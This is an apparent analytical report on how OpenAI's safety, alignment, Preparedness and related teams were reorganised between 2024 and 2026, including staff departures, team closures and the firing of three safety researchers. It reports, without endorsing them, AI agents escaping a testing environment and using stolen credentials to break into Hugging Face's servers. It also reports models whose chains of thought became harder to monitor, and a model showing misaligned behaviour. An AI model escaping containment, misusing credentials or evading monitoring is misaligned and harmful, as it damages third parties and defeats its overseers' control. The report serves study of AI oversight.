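The number of known departures supports Kokotajlo's figures, which imply that about 14 people left. The Decoder names seven who left between November 2023 and May 2024, and Goldman names eight more who left after Sutskever and Leike, for a total of 15. The match is only rough, because Kokotajlo didn't list the people he was counting.

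His estimate covers AGI safety at OpenAI, a broader group than Superalignment that probably includes governance researchers like himself. It leaves out staff who worked on the safety of current models. It comes from one critical former employee who had left in April, so he must have learned of later departures from others or from public announcements. He counted how many of an existing group remained, so if OpenAI hired new alignment researchers in the meantime, its total would have fallen by less than half.

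OpenAI did not dispute the numbers in its reply to Goldman. A spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and believed in its "scientific approach to addressing risk".

### Did members move to safeguards work?

None of these sources shows a member of Superalignment moving to safeguards work. Those that describe what happened to the people who stayed mention research teams or similar projects. Izmailov is the only named person who moved to other work inside OpenAI before leaving, and Bloomberg's report does not identify that work. The documented loss to alignment work at OpenAI came from resignations and dismissals.

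A change in the work is more likely than a transfer of people. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for "a very tight feedback loop" and "rigorous testing" in their reply to Leike. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models in development and less theory about how to make future models safe. Researchers who joined other teams under that policy may have spent more time on current models. This would have moved them away from superintelligence but not necessarily from alignment, because current models can also deceive users or cheat at tasks.

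The two fields also overlap in their methods. Goldman points out that some of the most effective ways to stop current models from writing malware or explaining how to make bioweapons came from AGI safety researchers. A former Superalignment member could have contributed to safeguards at OpenAI while doing much the same research as before.

The evidence is too thin to rule out individual transfers to Safety Systems. Almost none of the roughly 25 people have been named, so outsiders could easily have missed a handful who moved there. Those who did might have continued to do alignment work.

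## The growth of OpenAI's Safety Systems and Preparedness teams

OpenAI's Safety Systems team was responsible for making the company's current models safe to release. Preparedness, a smaller team, tested models for catastrophic capabilities. Both teams existed before OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in May 2024 and continued afterward. Any former Superalignment members who moved to safeguards work most likely went to Safety Systems. Whether any growth in the two teams reduced alignment work depends on where their staff came from and what those staff worked on.

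### What Safety Systems did

The work began with a written policy on what a model may and may not do, which researchers then trained the model to follow. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* mentions rule-based rewards among the projects of Johannes Heidecke, who later led the team. With rule-based rewards, the developer scores a model's answers against written rules and trains the model towards higher scores. The hard part is avoiding excessive refusals, because a model that refuses every question about poison is useless to a toxicologist. Model Safety Research, a group within Safety Systems, worked on this problem. In a job advertisement, OpenAI described the group's focus as enforcing "nuanced safety policies" without making models less helpful or capable.

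Testers then looked for weaknesses in the model before release. More than 70 outside experts helped test GPT-4o in 2024, according to OpenAI, and the weaknesses they found in early versions became tests for later ones. Launches also involved a lot of administration. OpenAI advertised for a program manager to track safety reviews and tables of known risks, and to make sure someone dealt with each risk.

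After OpenAI released a model, classifiers scanned for harmful content and staff investigated abuse. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to help write content policies and make moderation decisions, which let it revise its rules faster and reduced the amount of abusive material human moderators had to see. In autumn 2024 it introduced a moderation model based on GPT-4o that could check both images and text. With this automation, OpenAI could do much more safeguards work without hiring many more people, so a longer list of protections is weak evidence that the team grew.

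Some of this work may have belonged to other teams. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) assigns usage policies, monitoring and enforcement to "platform safety teams", which passed on what they learned to the teams that trained and tested models. OpenAI did not say whether the platform teams were part of Safety Systems, so a headcount for Safety Systems could include most of OpenAI's enforcement staff or almost none.

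Lilian Weng was head of Safety Systems by May 2024. She left OpenAI that November and later joined Thinking Machines Lab, a startup. Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as an AI safety analyst, succeeded her and ran the team until July 2026, when OpenAI put its safety teams under its head of alignment.

The team's growth under the two of them is hard to measure. Zico Kolter's 2026 figure of about 200 safety staff is not broken down by team, and there is no comparable earlier count.

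### What Preparedness measured

OpenAI announced its Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, in October 2023. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists the questions the team was meant to answer, such as how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them and what a thief could do with a stolen model.

OpenAI defined a "catastrophic" risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines four levels for each category of risk. A rating at either of the top two levels could block a release, and a "critical" rating could also stop development.

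| Category | What counts as "high" | What counts as "critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Developing valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, or carrying out a whole attack from a detailed plan | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in any software without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | Helping an expert to develop a new threat, or someone with basic training to create a known one | Helping an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or anyone at all to create a known one |
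| Persuasion | Being as persuasive as a person who can change opinion across a country | Convincing almost anyone to act against their own interest |
| Model autonomy | Doing open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards self-improvement | Surviving and copying itself with little instruction, escaping OpenAI's security, or doing AI research with no human involvement |

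The table simplifies the definitions, and OpenAI called the thresholds speculative. Some thresholds are much easier to test than others. A tester can check whether a model has produced a working exploit, but it is hard to see how they would safely measure whether it could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interest.

A model that could guide someone with one introductory biology course through making a known biological weapon would score "high" before protections were added. OpenAI could release it if refusal training and classifiers brought the score down to "medium". Preparedness measured the risk but had to call on other teams, including Safety Systems and Superalignment, to recommend protections, so a worrying test result could create work for safeguards staff.

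### How the results reached a decision

Preparedness sent monthly reports to OpenAI's leaders and to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. Madry said the group would include people from product, research and the three safety teams. The group could only make recommendations. The chief executive made the day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

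When Madry described this arrangement at a conference in December 2023, an audience member objected that a group made up entirely of OpenAI employees had an obvious selection bias. Madry agreed that people with similar experiences tend towards groupthink, but said the group would also draw on outside input and that OpenAI was trying to build a community of external testers and auditors.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Preparedness findings now went into a Capabilities Report on whether a model had crossed a threshold, while a separate Safeguards Report covered how the protections were designed and whether they worked. According to OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviewed both reports before advising on release. Safeguards staff therefore had to build protections and document that they worked. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update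 overall but criticized the company for dropping a promise to test versions of its models that it had fine-tuned for dangerous tasks.

### Three heads of Preparedness

In July 2024 OpenAI moved Madry to research on AI reasoning. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over Preparedness, and Tejal Patwardhan, one of its earliest members, ran it day to day. OpenAI did not announce the change publicly.

Candela was head of preparedness for less than a year. In April 2025 he wrote on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an intern on a healthcare applications team, to return to hands-on technical work. An OpenAI spokesperson said that several teams now shared the preparedness work, including those for capabilities, evaluations and safety mitigations. The Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, had taken over responsibility for governance. In early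 2026 OpenAI hired a new head of preparedness.

The head of preparedness had left, and the 2025 change spread the team's work across other teams. Although this resembles a dissolution, the number of people testing for dangerous capabilities could have risen at the same time. The title of head of preparedness is also weak evidence of how the work was organized, since OpenAI may have wanted one person to be responsible for it again without reuniting everyone who did it in one team.

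Madry and Candela are also among the few people in this history whose internal moves are known. Madry moved to reasoning research and Candela to healthcare, although the spokesperson said that Candela would probably stay involved in preparedness in some way. Neither is known to have moved between alignment and safeguards, so a count of transfers between those two fields would not include them.

### The Safety and Security Committee

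Two weeks after Sutskever and Leike resigned, OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five employees were also members: Madry, Weng, John Schulman, the head of security Matt Knight, and the new chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

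The committee could only make recommendations to the full board. Its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety processes. Morris observed that Leike's criticisms could draw scrutiny to Altman's role on the committee. As chief executive, Altman would be helping to review practices he was responsible for.

Altman was no longer a member when OpenAI announced the results of the review that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes an independent board committee chaired by Kolter, with D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as the other members. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models, and the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had addressed its concerns.

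It was not entirely clear whether the committee could delay a release by itself. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". By February 2025 the company attributed the authority to delay a release to the committee alone. A later news summary, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, describes a power to delay or halt releases, and adds that the committee's role was a key condition of OpenAI's agreements with regulators in California and Delaware.

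The new committee was more independent of management but included no employees. In May, the heads of alignment, Preparedness and Safety Systems had all been members. By September, Schulman had left the company and Madry had changed jobs, and OpenAI gave their successors no seats. Instead, representatives of the safety teams would meet with the committee regularly. The committee therefore relied on managers and safety staff for the information it needed to decide whether to delay a launch.

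### Alignment research after Superalignment

Schulman led OpenAI's alignment research as Head of Alignment Science after Superalignment ended, but he left in August 2024. By July 2026, Mia Glaese was head of alignment and a vice president of research, according to PYMNTS. It is unclear when she took over, or who led the work immediately after Schulman.

Glaese's two titles suggest that alignment was part of the research organization, where OpenAI had said it would put Superalignment's work. In September 2024, the company announced that it had "reorganized research, safety, and policy teams" to improve collaboration. It did not list the teams or people affected, so alignment researchers could have changed managers then without outsiders noticing.

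Safety Systems had its own alignment researchers. In an advertisement for its Safety Oversight Research team, OpenAI listed "scalable oversight" among the topics, meaning ways to supervise models on work that people cannot easily check. Superalignment's weak-to-strong experiments addressed the same problem, but the oversight team was supposed to use its advances to make OpenAI's deployed models safe.

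OpenAI had also changed its view of how AGI would arrive. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said it used to see the arrival of AGI as a single, sudden moment. On that view, the only way to prepare was to practice for that moment. It said it now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

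If AI progress is gradual, it is reasonable to do alignment research on models already in use, because their failures are good evidence about how later models will fail. But this depends on the failures staying similar. Superalignment's founders had worried about systems people could no longer supervise reliably, and a method that works while people can check a model's answers might fail once they can't. A lab could therefore keep the same number of alignment researchers and still do less work on the problem Superalignment was created to solve.

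By late 2026 OpenAI was publishing on both alignment and safeguards. Its *Safety* news page lists nine items dated from October 7 to November 9, 2026. One of them, *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, is about alignment. Another is an update to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, which bears on both fields. Several others concern misuse or the protection of users, including a report on deceptive "false front" operations and new protections for teenagers. The list suggests that alignment remained part of OpenAI's public work, but it doesn't measure research effort, because OpenAI chooses what to announce and single posts could represent very different amounts of work.

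### Where the new staff came from

Preparedness relied at least partly on outside recruitment. Madry came from MIT, and he said in his December 2023 talk that the team was hiring. OpenAI also ran a public contest for ideas about catastrophic misuse, which hundreds of people entered. OpenAI offered up to ten winners $25,000 each in credits for using its models, and planned to look for recruits among the top entrants. The timing also makes a transfer from Superalignment less likely, since OpenAI founded Preparedness seven months before it disbanded that team.

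Preparedness may also have lost people in the same wave of departures. Madry named two early members of his team, Todor and Kevin. Todor is probably Todor Markov, whom Goldman lists among the AGI safety researchers who had left OpenAI by August 2024. If so, the losses that Daniel Kokotajlo described extended beyond alignment to at least one person who had worked on dangerous-capability evaluations.

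Safety Systems also advertised for researchers, and some of the jobs called for alignment experience. For the safety oversight job, OpenAI asked for at least four years in AI safety, especially in areas such as training models on human feedback and collaboration between people and AI. Leike's old team had worked on these subjects, so a former Superalignment member would have been well qualified. Safety Systems could also have drawn talent away from alignment work outside OpenAI without taking anyone from the company's own alignment teams.

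Most of Kolter's 200 must have come from somewhere other than Superalignment. Even if all of that team's roughly 25 remaining members had moved to Safety Systems and stayed, they would have made up only about an eighth of the total. We don't know how much of the growth came from these transfers, because we don't know how many safety staff OpenAI had in 2024. Twenty-five transfers would equal half of the later increase if it had 150, but only a sixth if it had 50. The calculation also leaves out alignment researchers who had never belonged to Superalignment.

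New hiring is therefore the best-supported explanation for the growth of OpenAI's safeguards work, and the only one with direct evidence. No named person is known to have moved from alignment research to Safety Systems or Preparedness after May 2024, but this is limited evidence against transfers because internal moves by junior researchers rarely become public. The share of the growth that came from transfers is unknown, and determining it would require staff lists from 2024 and 2026.

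## Three short-lived OpenAI teams: AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Model Behavior

Between October 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI closed two more teams, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and merged another, Model Behavior, into a larger research group. These changes offer little evidence that the company was moving alignment researchers into safeguards work, because AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment did little alignment or safeguards work, and Model Behavior's researchers went to a team that trains models.

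| | AGI Readiness | Mission Alignment | Model Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Miles Brundage | Joshua Achiam | Joanne Jang |
| Start | Unclear | September 2024 | Unclear |
| End | October 2024 | Early 2026 | August 2025 |
| Staff at the end | Unclear | 7 | About 14 |
| Remit | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Promoting OpenAI's mission | ChatGPT's personality |
| Where staff went | Economists to the chief economist, others to various teams | Various teams | Post Training |
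| Form of change | Dissolution | Dissolution | Merger |
| Main kind of work | Neither | Neither | Alignment, mixed with product design |

### AGI Readiness

The AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on how ready the world was for more advanced AI, according to Quartz. Brundage used "ready" to mean roughly that people could develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI safely and to good effect. He had worked at OpenAI for six years, first as a research scientist on the policy team and then as head of policy research. He mainly studied the effects of language models and AI agents on society, the regulation of frontier AI, and compute governance, which means regulating AI through the chips it runs on (ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*).

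The AGI Readiness team did mostly policy research. Rosie Campbell, who worked closely with Brundage, dealt with policy on dangerous-capability evaluations, AI agents and possible AI sentience. Her work on evaluations bears on both alignment and safeguards, but the team mainly studied how institutions should prepare for AGI. OpenAI treats this as a separate field. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* distinguishes "societal disruption", such as rising inequality, from the risks of misuse and misaligned AI.

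On October 23, 2024, Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI was disbanding the team. According to Fortune (2024), he said its staff were being "distributed among other teams". The economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, would move under Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Brundage wrote that they had belonged to AGI Readiness "until recently", so OpenAI may have started breaking up the team before his announcement.

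Brundage said he left partly because he wanted to publish more freely. He thought it reasonable for a company to limit what its researchers publish, and had helped write OpenAI's rules on this, but the limits had become too much for him. He also wanted to be independent and to work on problems that affect the whole industry, and he felt he had already told OpenAI's executives and board much of what he thought the company needed to do.

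He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab was ready for AGI, and that the world wasn't either. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He added that whether the labs and the world were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

Unlike Jan Leike, Brundage did not say that OpenAI had given his team too few resources. The company offered to support his later work, and he wrote in a public post about leaving that he was excited to see it invest more in safety culture. This is only weak evidence that he was satisfied, since someone who hopes a company will improve has a reason not to discourage safety-minded people from working there. But none of his reasons for leaving involves a shift towards safeguards.

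莊 reports in *OpenAI再失一名元老！首席未來學家月底離職、服務逾9年、敢跟馬斯克拍桌* that Brundage later founded a nonprofit with Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher, to press AI labs to meet high safety standards. Campbell left OpenAI soon after Brundage.

### Mission Alignment

On September 25, 2024, the day Mira Murati resigned as chief technology officer, Sam Altman announced that Achiam would become head of mission alignment. Tong and Varghese (2024) list Achiam's new job among several promotions that Altman announced in response to her resignation. A month later, Brundage wrote that Achiam was still building the mission alignment team and that the two of them were arranging for it to take over some AGI Readiness projects.

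Altman wrote that Achiam would work across the company to "get all pieces (and culture) right" so that OpenAI could succeed at its mission. Telangana Today confused Achiam's new title with that of chief scientist, a job that Jakub Pachocki already held.

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* first reported the team's closure in early 2026. OpenAI had transferred the team's seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks. Panda (2026), in *OpenAI restructures mission alignment team, appoints Joshua Achiam as ‘Chief Futurist’*, reports that OpenAI called the change a "routine reorganisation". Panda puts the number of transferred staff at six or seven and says their new teams were not known.

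Achiam became OpenAI's chief futurist. In *Introducing Our Chief Futurist*, he described the job as studying how the world will change in response to AI. He also worked with Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, on government regulation.

He held the new post for less than six months. In July 2026 he announced that he would leave on July 24, after almost nine years at the company. According to Expansión (2026), he gave no specific reason, but said he had long been considering the decision and thought he could work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. OpenAI had not named a successor when he made the announcement.

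### The confusion with the Alignment team

The press gave two incompatible accounts of what Mission Alignment did. Platformer reported that OpenAI created the team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Other outlets described a technical team that made AI models safe. Infobae, for example, reported that the team developed methods for making AI follow human intent.

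The technical description closely matches OpenAI's earlier description of a different group, its Alignment research team. The table compares the two, with Infobae's Spanish paraphrased in English.

| What the press wrote about Mission Alignment | What OpenAI wrote about alignment research |
|---|---|
| Keeping models "safe, trustworthy, and aligned with human values" (Panda) | Keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values" (job advertisement) |
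| Developing methods for AI to follow human intent consistently (Infobae) | Developing "methodologies that enable AI to robustly follow human intent" (job advertisement) |
| Preventing behavior that is catastrophic or hard to control (Infobae) | Systems that "avoid catastrophic behavior, and remain controllable" (research blog) |

The job advertisement is OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment*, and the blog text is from *Hello World*, the first post on OpenAI's alignment research blog. Both concern the work of machine-learning researchers. The advertised job involves designing experiments on how alignment changes as models get more computing power, and building ways for people to supervise AI systems on complex tasks.

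This wording did not originally refer to Mission Alignment. OpenAI had used the same description in an advertisement for a research manager for its Alignment team, and a job site had a copy by September 16, 2024, nine days before Altman announced Achiam's new role. OpenAI was still advertising for Alignment researchers in late 2026, months after it had closed Mission Alignment.

OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Alignment* describes the Alignment team's purpose in almost the same words as the blog, about avoiding catastrophic behavior and staying controllable. A member of that team announced the blog in *Announcing*, and the blog's first post ended with a note that the Alignment and Safety Systems teams were hiring.

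Platformer's description fits the evidence better. It agrees with Altman's letter, which he wrote more than a year before the closure, when he had no need to play down what OpenAI was losing. It also agrees with Achiam's biography in OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), which says that as head of Mission Alignment he supported the company in "defining and evangelizing the mission". The team may have done somewhat more than promote the mission, since it was due to take over some of Brundage's projects, but those came from a policy team and would not have made it a machine-learning group.

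On the available evidence, Achiam probably never had a formal role in approving launches, although 吕 (2026), in *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, wrote that he lost the power to review new products before launch when he became chief futurist. Such a power would have made the team more important to safeguards, but neither Altman's letter nor the biography mentions it. OpenAI had publicly given its Safety Advisory Group the job of advising on releases, and a committee of its board the power to delay them.

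The mistake probably came from the names. "Mission alignment" means keeping the company true to its mission, whereas alignment research is about aligning models. A reporter who searched OpenAI's website for a description of its "alignment team" would have found the job advertisement and the blog, and could easily have assumed that they described the team in the news.

Achiam's start at OpenAI as a safety researcher made the mistake more plausible. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, he testified that Musk had once called him a jackass during an argument about AI safety, and colleagues gave him a golden statue of a jackass to honor him for speaking up. When he left, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed him among the departures from OpenAI's "safety and alignment teams". This reasonably describes his career, but it doesn't mean OpenAI lost the head of its alignment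 research.

Reporters had attributed the other team's remit to Mission Alignment, so its closure seemed to leave OpenAI with nobody dedicated to alignment. Infobae wrote that a team devoted exclusively to safety and alignment had disappeared, and that its work would now have to compete with the company's other priorities. Panda wrote that OpenAI had disbanded a core safety team for the second time, after Superalignment. Readers who remembered how Superalignment ended had good reason to believe this. The mistake also implied that only seven people had been doing all of OpenAI's alignment work.

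### Model Behavior

Of the three teams, Model Behavior did the most alignment work. Jang founded it, and its roughly 14 researchers shaped ChatGPT's personality. In an August 2025 memo, chief research officer Mark Chen told staff that the team would join Post Training and report to its leader, Max Schwarzer, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. Post Training improves OpenAI's models after pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text.

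An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the changes to TechCrunch. KnowTechie's *OpenAI reshuffles AI personality team, starts new OAI Labs* gives the same details but relies on the same memo, so it is weaker evidence than the spokesperson's confirmation. Jang stayed at OpenAI and started OAI Labs, a research team meant to invent new ways for people to work with AI.

A model's personality can affect what people do. Suppose a man tells ChatGPT that he has stopped taking his heart medicine because he feels fine. If the developers trained the model mainly to please people, it might congratulate him. A filter that looks for malicious users would be little help, because he is not trying to misuse the model. Preventing this response is alignment work because the fault is in how the model behaves. OpenAI's examples of misaligned AI include a model that influences people to do things they otherwise wouldn't.

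Other personality work, such as making answers shorter or jokes funnier, is product design and has little to do with safety. There is no public breakdown of the team's time, so we can't tell how much of the work was alignment.

OpenAI has continued this kind of work within post-training. It has advertised jobs on an Agent Post-training Personality team, which studies what makes an AI agent thoughtful, clear and "appropriately proactive". The team's researchers turn their findings into tests, training data and reward signals, the scores a model is trained to increase. OpenAI says "personality" means much more here than writing style or likability. We don't know whether any of Jang's former researchers are on this team, but its responsibilities are similar to Model Behavior's.

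The merger could have helped or harmed the work. People in Post Training should find it easier to influence a model during training. But they now answer to a manager who is also responsible for the model's other abilities. If a change makes the model more willing to contradict users but lowers its scores elsewhere, Schwarzer can decide within his own team whether to keep it. Before the merger, Jang could have argued against him as the head of a separate team.

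### Did the closures move anyone to safeguards?

None of the staff whose new jobs are public moved to safeguards work. AGI Readiness's economists went to work under the chief economist, Model Behavior's researchers joined Post Training, Achiam took his futurist role and Jang moved to OAI Labs. The new jobs of the rest of AGI Readiness and the staff of Mission Alignment are not public.

Even if all seven Mission Alignment employees had joined safeguards teams, they would have been less than 4% of the roughly 200 people who worked on safety at OpenAI in 2026. Their move also wouldn't have been a shift from alignment to safeguards, because they had not been doing alignment research.

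Some former AGI Readiness staff could have joined Safety Systems without doing safeguards work. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Trustworthy AI* describes a group within Safety Systems that studies the effects of AI on society, including how the public could have a say in the values of AI models and what happens when people treat AI systems as if they were human. A policy researcher who joined that group would appear on the organization chart as having moved to a mainly safeguards team, but might be doing much the same research as before.

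### What OpenAI gave up

OpenAI kept working on model personality after merging Model Behavior, so the main loss was a separate leader for that work. The closure of Mission Alignment is harder to assess. Brundage argued in his farewell that culture matters especially at frontier labs, because regulation leaves many decisions to the people who work there. If he is right, a team that reminds employees of the company's mission could improve safety without doing research. But OpenAI already had about 1,700 employees in October 2024, and a team of seven could have only limited influence on them.

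The end of AGI Readiness was probably the greater loss. Brundage advised OpenAI's executives and board, and his job did not depend on getting a product released. Chatterji's economists could take over studying AI's effects on jobs, and the Preparedness staff could take over testing what models could do, but neither group was assigned to tell OpenAI's leaders whether the company as a whole was ready for AGI. Some of AGI Readiness's projects were supposed to go to Mission Alignment, which OpenAI closed little more than a year later.

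## The 2026 merger of OpenAI's safety and research teams

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment. The change affected the managers of OpenAI's main safety teams, whereas the closure of Mission Alignment a few months earlier had affected only seven people. By early October OpenAI had also reorganized its testing for catastrophic risks, investigated an attack by its AI agents and dismissed three safety researchers.

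### The new reporting line

Zeff reported the change in Wired on July 10, citing a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Glaese, who had been vice president of research and head of alignment, became vice president of research and safety, and the safety teams would report to her. Johannes Heidecke, the head of Safety Systems, told staff that week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led other safety teams at OpenAI, took over as interim head and reported to Glaese.

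The change may have been smaller than it looked. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, described the merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader. The September 2024 reorganization fits that description. If Heidecke already reported to someone in research, the merger mainly added Glaese to the reporting chain above Safety Systems.

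Chen told staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate.

An invented case shows why speed would have this effect. Two weeks before a launch, testers find that a model explains too much about growing a dangerous virus. Alignment researchers could retrain the model to refuse, which might delay the launch. Safeguards staff could instead build a classifier to block the answers, which would be quicker but might miss some. If the two groups have different managers who disagree, someone above them has to decide, and short release cycles leave little time for escalating the decision. After the merger, Glaese could make the decision herself.

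In the week of the memo, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, a model that required work from both groups. OpenAI said the model showed concerning forms of misaligned behavior compared with earlier models. Once such a model is in use, alignment researchers have to find out why it misbehaves while other staff monitor it and limit the damage.

Chen told employees in his memo that the demands on safety were increasing, but the published excerpts don't show whether Glaese got more staff or computing power to meet them.

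### Safeguards under an alignment manager

The merger put OpenAI's head of Safety Systems under its head of alignment. The common account of these years, in which labs moved people from alignment to safeguards, would lead us to expect some alignment researchers to end up under the head of Safety Systems instead. Zeff names nobody who changed from one kind of work to the other.

A new reporting line is still weak evidence about the work itself. For example, Glaese's alignment researchers may have found it harder to refuse urgent requests from safeguards colleagues once they shared a boss.

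The merger continued after the first memo. In mid-August Axios, citing Wired, described a "messy reorganization" of the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models. Sandhini Agarwal, another experienced safety manager, had left in July. She had led the Safety Advisory Group, the employee committee that advises on releases. After her departure and Heidecke's, Glaese was reorganizing the teams without two of the people who knew most about how they had worked.

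### Did OpenAI disband Preparedness?

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that tested models for catastrophic capabilities, at the end of July. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and TNW repeated the claim with the Financial Times as their only source. TNW later acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

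"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain.

| | Financial Times, as relayed by TNW | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible for the work | Senior staff in existing teams, divided by subject | Research leaders, divided by subject |
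| Whether the team still exists | No, OpenAI disbanded it at the end of July | Yes |
| Reason for the change | Streamlining before OpenAI sells shares to the public | Not addressed in the statement |
| Who oversees all the subjects | No single team | Saachi Jain |

OpenAI and the Financial Times agree on the division by subject but disagree about whether the subject leaders and their staff still form a team. Naming the team's head and members would support OpenAI's position, but its statement named neither. It did not mention Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic as head of preparedness early in the year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. If he still ran the team, the subject leaders would normally report to him. The omission slightly favors the Financial Times's account, although a spokesperson's brief reply is weak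 evidence of how a company is organized.

Whether a team remains matters because some risks span more than one subject. An AI agent that breaks into computers without instructions is dangerous both because it can hack and because it acts on its own. Two specialists could each judge their half of the problem tolerable and miss the combination. Jain could see both halves, but she was also running the rest of Safety Systems.

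Neither account describes a shift from alignment to safeguards. Preparedness evaluated models for dangerous capabilities, which serves both fields, and TNW wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI had said in April 2025 that several teams shared the preparedness work, so the arrangement wasn't entirely new.

### The order of events

Between the merger and the change to Preparedness, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), a swarm of agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers, looking for information they needed for a task. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to July 11–13.

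| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 10 | Wired reports the merger |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| July 20 | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible |
| End of July | OpenAI changes Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| August 18 | TNW publishes OpenAI's denial that it disbanded the team |
| Start of October | OpenAI confirms that it has dismissed three researchers |

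The merger cannot have been a response to the attack, because Chen had already announced it to staff. It could have been a response to earlier problems, such as the misaligned behavior of GPT-5.6. The merger probably didn't cause the attack either, since new managers are unlikely to have weakened a testing environment within days. It could still have contributed indirectly, if weeks of planning for it distracted the people responsible for containing the agents.

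By contrast, if the Financial Times has the date right, the Preparedness team ended after the attack, so losing it can't have contributed. By then, OpenAI also knew that its agents had probably broken into another company. This doesn't show that the attack led to the change, because managers may have planned the change earlier, and the reported reason was the coming share sale.

### Alignment researchers as investigators

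The agents had attacked Hugging Face without being told to by any outside user, so OpenAI needed alignment researchers to explain the models' conduct. At least two joined the investigation.

Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate. Mikita Balesni also worked on the incident. Both specialized in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer or act. If a model writes that it intends to cheat, a person or another model can catch it. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* describes how OpenAI researchers read the agents' chains of thought to determine what had happened.

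The investigation was close to a temporary reassignment for Korbak and Balesni, though nobody called it that. It took time from their research, but it was still alignment work, applied to a real failure. The attack is therefore weak evidence that incidents turn alignment researchers into safeguards staff.

OpenAI also relied on outsiders for some of this work. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help it analyze the agents' logs.

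### The October dismissals

At the start of October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information, according to AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. They were Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni all did work related to alignment, which they describe in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. Korbak had been investigating why the chains of thought of models in the class of Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, had become harder to monitor. Balesni tested models for misalignment and studied its causes. Wang helped lead the program on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough to use.

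OpenAI and the three safety researchers it dismissed disagree about the reason. The company's research leaders wrote that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", and that the decision was not about raising safety concerns, but they gave no details of the breach. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints their full statement.

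The researchers deny leaking confidential information and say they never received a written explanation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups.

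Wang said the company's stated reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She said she had permission to use the mailbox for recruiting and later asked OpenAI to remove her access. She also said that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

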